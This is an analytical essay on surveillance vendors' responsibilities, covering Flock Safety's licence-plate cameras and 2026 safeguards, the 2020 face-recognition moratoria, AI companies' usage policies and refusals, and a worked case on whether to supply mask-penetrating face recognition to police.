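In December 2025 Langley, Flock's CEO, emailed police clients that they and Flock were "under coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness" and were using public records requests as a weapon. Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, and an officer for 41 years, replied that residents were raising concerns about surveillance and that this was "democracy in action" (Van Pelt, *Flock CEO Claims Watching the Watchers is Unfair and One-Sided*). He then cancelled the city's contract, the Augusta Free Press reported. A month later Flock said that activists were "trying to let murderers go free" (Stanley,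 2026, *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics as More Americans Question Mass Driver Surveillance*).

Langley apologised in July 2026. He told Forbes that the "terroristic" remark was a mistake, that some groups had valid criticisms, and that mapping cameras was fine if nobody was committing a crime. Freeman welcomed the apology but said he still opposed mass surveillance.

The apology concerned critics, but Flock's cameras also record people protesting about other things. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026) describes a 2025 webinar in which a Flock manager explained how police could use the company's software to watch parades, bike races and the No Kings marches against President Trump. The software shows feeds from plate readers, drones and other cameras on one screen.

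### What did Flock change?

In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley announced new rules for customers on 13 August 2026. The sharpest replies came from the ACLU, in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), and from EFF.

| Change | Flock's reason | Critics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras keep records for 7 days by default, down from 30 | Police make over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week | ACLU recommends 48 hours, and police can still choose longer |
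| "Evidence Mode" keeps records for an active case | Some investigations take longer | It could store the journeys of drivers nobody suspects |
| Officers must enter a case code, except in emergencies | An optional version gave promising results | Officers satisfied an earlier "reason" box by typing "hehehe" |
| A tool flags unusual searches and locks the user out | Its reviews have led to arrests of officers | Nobody independent has evaluated it |
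| A city can choose which crimes other forces may search its records for | The city might allow murder and exclude immigration | Officers can pick a permitted reason that isn't true |

The shorter period covers fewer cameras than the headlines suggested. Existing police customers keep their current periods unless they choose the new one, and Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* explains that the default doesn't apply to businesses.

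Langley's figures are also hard to reconcile. He told The Drive that police would solve 30% fewer of their Flock cases if records were kept for 14 days instead of 30, but he later recommended seven days. Both figures could be right, because the 90% figure excludes searches for a full plate, which may go further back. A council choosing a retention period would need to see the data behind both.

The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August after Flock's audit tool revealed misuse, as Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. But as the ACLU points out, nobody knows whether such tools catch 95% of offenders or 5%. An independent tester could find out by planting improper searches and counting how many the tool flags.

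Langley had long argued that lawmakers should set the limits. Explaining the changes in The Verge's *Flock CEO*, he said that legislation was slow, that requiring case codes was an obvious way to curb abuse, and that "we got this one wrong". Flock also had commercial reasons to act. DeFlock counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras since January, and Langley hopes legislators will impose similar rules on his competitors. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" from a company in "panic mode".

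Case codes are useful even if Flock introduced them only because it was under pressure. EFF makes a stronger objection, that nothing stops Flock from reversing the changes if police move to another supplier. EFF wants legislators to require a warrant before police search old records of a particular car. Frommer agrees that judges should decide. A case code shows only that an officer has opened a case, but a judge can refuse the search.

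None of the new rules makes the cameras easier to evade. Langley wrote in the same announcement that Flock retrains its plate-reading models every week as plate designs change. Weekly retraining would let Flock respond quickly to patterned plates, though the company doesn't describe it as a response to them.

### What became of the 2020 pauses?

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted face recognition within days of one another. The differences in how they worded their promises have mattered since.

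IBM told Congress it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance. Three years later it signed a £54.7 million contract to build a British government system that would match fingerprints and, in later stages, faces for immigration officials and police. Wilding notes in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM itself had described searching for one face among many as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance. IBM replied that the system compares a suspect with a database and cannot take in video. Software without video can't scan a march as it passes, but an officer could still submit a photograph of one marcher.

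On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face recognition service, Rekognition, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that, according to archived copies of the company's terms, by 26 June 2020 the pause covered only the face comparison feature, and only in criminal investigations. In January 2024, a government inventory revealed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find things like weapons and nudity in images. When Computer Weekly asked whether the pause covered federal agencies, Amazon answered that it had not relaxed the pause and that nothing in the inventory showed a breach.

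The pause remains in the current terms from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with an exception for missing persons. But the terms set conditions for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in a criminal investigation, and their definition of that phrase would cover the FBI. A trained person must examine the evidence before acting on a match. The agency must publish how it uses the technology, and except in emergencies it needs a warrant or similar independent review before putting a particular person under sustained surveillance. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police despite its promise, and Amazon denies the allegation.

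Microsoft has barred US police departments from its face recognition service since 11 June 2020. Since 2022, new customers have also had to apply for access and state what they want the service for, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* also forbids persistent tracking of people without their consent. The company turned down a Californian police department that wanted live face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

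Microsoft's promise has been the easiest to check because it names a customer and a product. When a promise uses the terms "mass surveillance" or "general purpose", the company that made it decides what they cover. But even a clear promise binds only the company that made it, and American police could still buy face recognition from Clearview AI and others.

### Withdrawing a service after the sale

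In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

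The company could act because the unit was renting its servers. But it had promised not to look at customers' data, so it worked from its own business records and depended on journalists to tell it what to look for. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first article, so the withdrawal probably didn't delete anything.

OpenAI can review its users' conversations with ChatGPT. In February 2025 it banned some accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool meant to monitor social media for calls to protest in Western countries. According to OpenAI, the account holders said the tool sent reports to Chinese authorities. In October 2025 the company banned more accounts, which were apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help planning a system to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the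 authorities considered high-risk. The bans may not have stopped the social media tool, which OpenAI thought probably ran on an open-weight model.

In 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with its own government over the use of its model, Claude. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI, since agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can combine them into a picture of anybody's life. The department replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a supplier shouldn't dictate how the military operates.

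In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department and said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

The department's argument resembles Langley's old one, that elected officials should set the limits. But often no court or legislature has considered and approved the use of AI that the department calls "lawful", which weakens the argument. Anthropic also refused openly, and the department could turn to other suppliers, so the company was declining to take part rather than vetoing the use. The consequences for Anthropic were serious enough that a smaller company might have given in.

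### What do the written policies cover?

Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect in September 2025, forbids customers from using its models to track people without their consent or to find material that a government wants to censor. The company can relax some rules for selected government agencies, but when it introduced these exceptions in 2024, it said the limits on censorship and domestic surveillance would remain.

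A usage policy binds customers, while Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the model itself should behave. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether people gain and use power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check them, and whether they act openly. A passage added in September 2025 to OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate.

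These rules work best when a request reveals its purpose, as a plan to track Uyghurs does. An engineer who asks for code to recognise partly covered faces may want to protect a benefits office from fraud or to identify people at a protest march, and the code would be the same. A chatbot can ask what the code is for, but the engineer may lie. The company that sells the finished camera knows who its customer is, so it is better placed to decide.

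### The 2020 recommendations

Albert and colleagues based their proposals for vendors on earlier efforts to restrain commercial spyware. The UN Guiding Principles, to which they want vendors to commit, are not binding. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and they ask a company to practise "due diligence", which has four steps:

1. Find out how its products and customers may harm people's rights, partly by consulting those people.
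2. Change its decisions in response.
3. Check whether the changes worked.
4. Report publicly on what it did.

A company that helped cause harm should help remedy it. If a customer caused the harm with the company's product, the company should use its influence over the customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

Flock's history suggests that the first step would have been worth taking early. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen officers making searches out of private curiosity, because they had done the same with older databases. Flock decided to make its main safeguards compulsory nine years after it was founded. By then, The Washington Post had found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, in many cases to track partners, former partners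 or relatives.

Albert and colleagues also proposed that vendors turn away customers with poor human rights records. Another of their recommendations, refusing only to harden a customer's system against protesters, is less drastic because the customer keeps the system it has bought. But this is harder than it sounds, because companies usually improve one model and send it to everybody. A vendor that hardened its software for a bank would have to keep an older version for the customers it didn't trust. Those customers would notice that their version was falling behind, which is another reason to tell them openly about the refusal.

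Their proposal for "human rights by design" would build limits into the product, requiring systems to log their use and any attacks on them, and perhaps to switch themselves off when they detect misuse. The two logs expose different people. A log of use records which officer searched for whom, and when. It helps to catch an officer who is stalking someone, but it must be kept secure because it also contains the plate or face the officer searched for. A log of attacks records people who tried to avoid the system. If it includes their pictures, times and locations, it lists everyone who covered their face at a march, and the police could use better software to identify them years later.

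A vendor can find out that its product is failing without such a list. It could count failures by type and by week across all its customers, delete the images, and withhold any count small enough to point to one event. For debugging, engineers could recreate the problem with paid volunteers wearing scarves. A customer that insists on keeping the images probably wants them for something other than maintenance.

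The paper's concession about spyware, that voluntary practices struggle to overcome organised abuse, also applies here. Flock made its audit tool optional, and after 16 weeks only about a third of its customers had turned it on. The departments that most need an audit have the least reason to volunteer for one. This is an argument for compulsory safeguards. A vendor can impose them on its customers, but only a legislature can impose them on all vendors.

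### A police force asks for software that works through masks

Suppose a city police force already uses a company's face recogniser. The force asks the company for a version that can identify people in masks, citing a series of armed robberies. It wants to use this version on photographs from crime scenes and on live cameras in the city centre. The city has independent courts, and wearing a mask there is legal.

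**Who evades?** Everyone wearing a mask in the robbery photographs is either a suspect or a bystander whom an officer can rule out, but the masked people in the city centre include patients, cyclists, religious women, marchers and perhaps a robber. The company should answer these two requests separately.

**Who is harmed?** If the company refuses both, some robbers will go free and may rob again. If it agrees to the live cameras, they will be able to name people at every demonstration in the city centre. Searching a crime-scene photograph mainly endangers lookalikes. The expected number of innocent people in each set of results is

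$$E = N\times q$$

where *N* is the number of photographs of other people in the police database and *q* is the chance that the software wrongly matches any one of them. With 500,000 photographs and a chance of one in 100,000, each search returns five innocent people. Suppose the force makes 100 searches a year and the new software finds the robber in 60 of them, compared with 10 now. It also returns innocent people 500 times. If the company raised the threshold so that *q* fell to one in a million, the software might find 45 robbers and return innocent people 50 times. Losing 15 leads to avoid 450 false ones seems right when a lead can bring armed officers to someone's door.

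**What limits are enforceable?** A limit in a contract depends on somebody noticing a breach, and the vendor can change the terms. Flock's standard terms used to include a promise not to sell customers' data, and Stanley found the promise missing from the version of February 2026. The police in Mountain View, California, discovered early that year that Flock had silently enabled a setting that gave federal agencies access, according to a City of Berkeley (2026) document. The document also warns that Flock may transfer its contract with Berkeley to a buyer without the city's consent. Limits in the software are firmer, though each has a weakness:

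| Limit | How the company could enforce it | How the force could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No scanning of crowds | The software accepts single photographs and no video | Submit stills from footage of a march, one at a time |
| A warrant for every search | The software checks the warrant number with the court | Obtain one warrant and submit a different photograph |
| No storage of covered faces | The company's servers delete each image after the search | Keep a copy and submit it again |
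| Permission ends after a year | The company switches off the feature unless it renews it | Run a copy that works without the company's servers |

The company can block the second route by having the court attach the approved photograph to the warrant. It should block the last by keeping the feature on its own servers and never handing over the model. It could then disable the feature if a customer misused it, as Microsoft disabled services for the Israeli unit. An outside auditor should compare a sample of searches with the court's files, because the company has a financial interest in finding nothing wrong.

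**Who can appeal?** A man arrested after a face recognition match can challenge the match only if he knows about it. The company should require the force to tell suspects and their lawyers that it used face recognition, and to disclose the other names the software returned. People the police investigated and then dropped may never hear about the search, so somebody must be able to complain for them. A police oversight board with access to the search log could do this, and the company should agree in advance to suspend the feature if the board finds serious misuse.

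The company should refuse the live cameras, because any setting that let them identify the robber through a mask would also let them identify the marchers, and the force would control the watchlist. It should agree to the crime-scene searches if the force accepts the warrant, the auditor and disclosure to the defence. If the force rejects any of these conditions, or wants a copy to run on its own servers, the company should refuse the searches too.

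The answer would change in another city. If the courts there took orders from the government, or if marching in a mask were itself a serious crime, a warrant would protect nobody and the company should refuse everything. The company could reconsider the cameras in a city with a strong law on live searches, such as one that allowed them only to find a kidnapper or stop an imminent attack and required an independent judge to approve each name on the list.

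The force may reply that a competitor will sell it the whole package. One might, but it may charge more or do the job less well, and the force would have to explain to the city council why it turned down a supplier that asked for warrants. The company should give the council its reasons in writing. If it later finds that officers have been submitting stills from a march, it should switch the feature off and tell the council.
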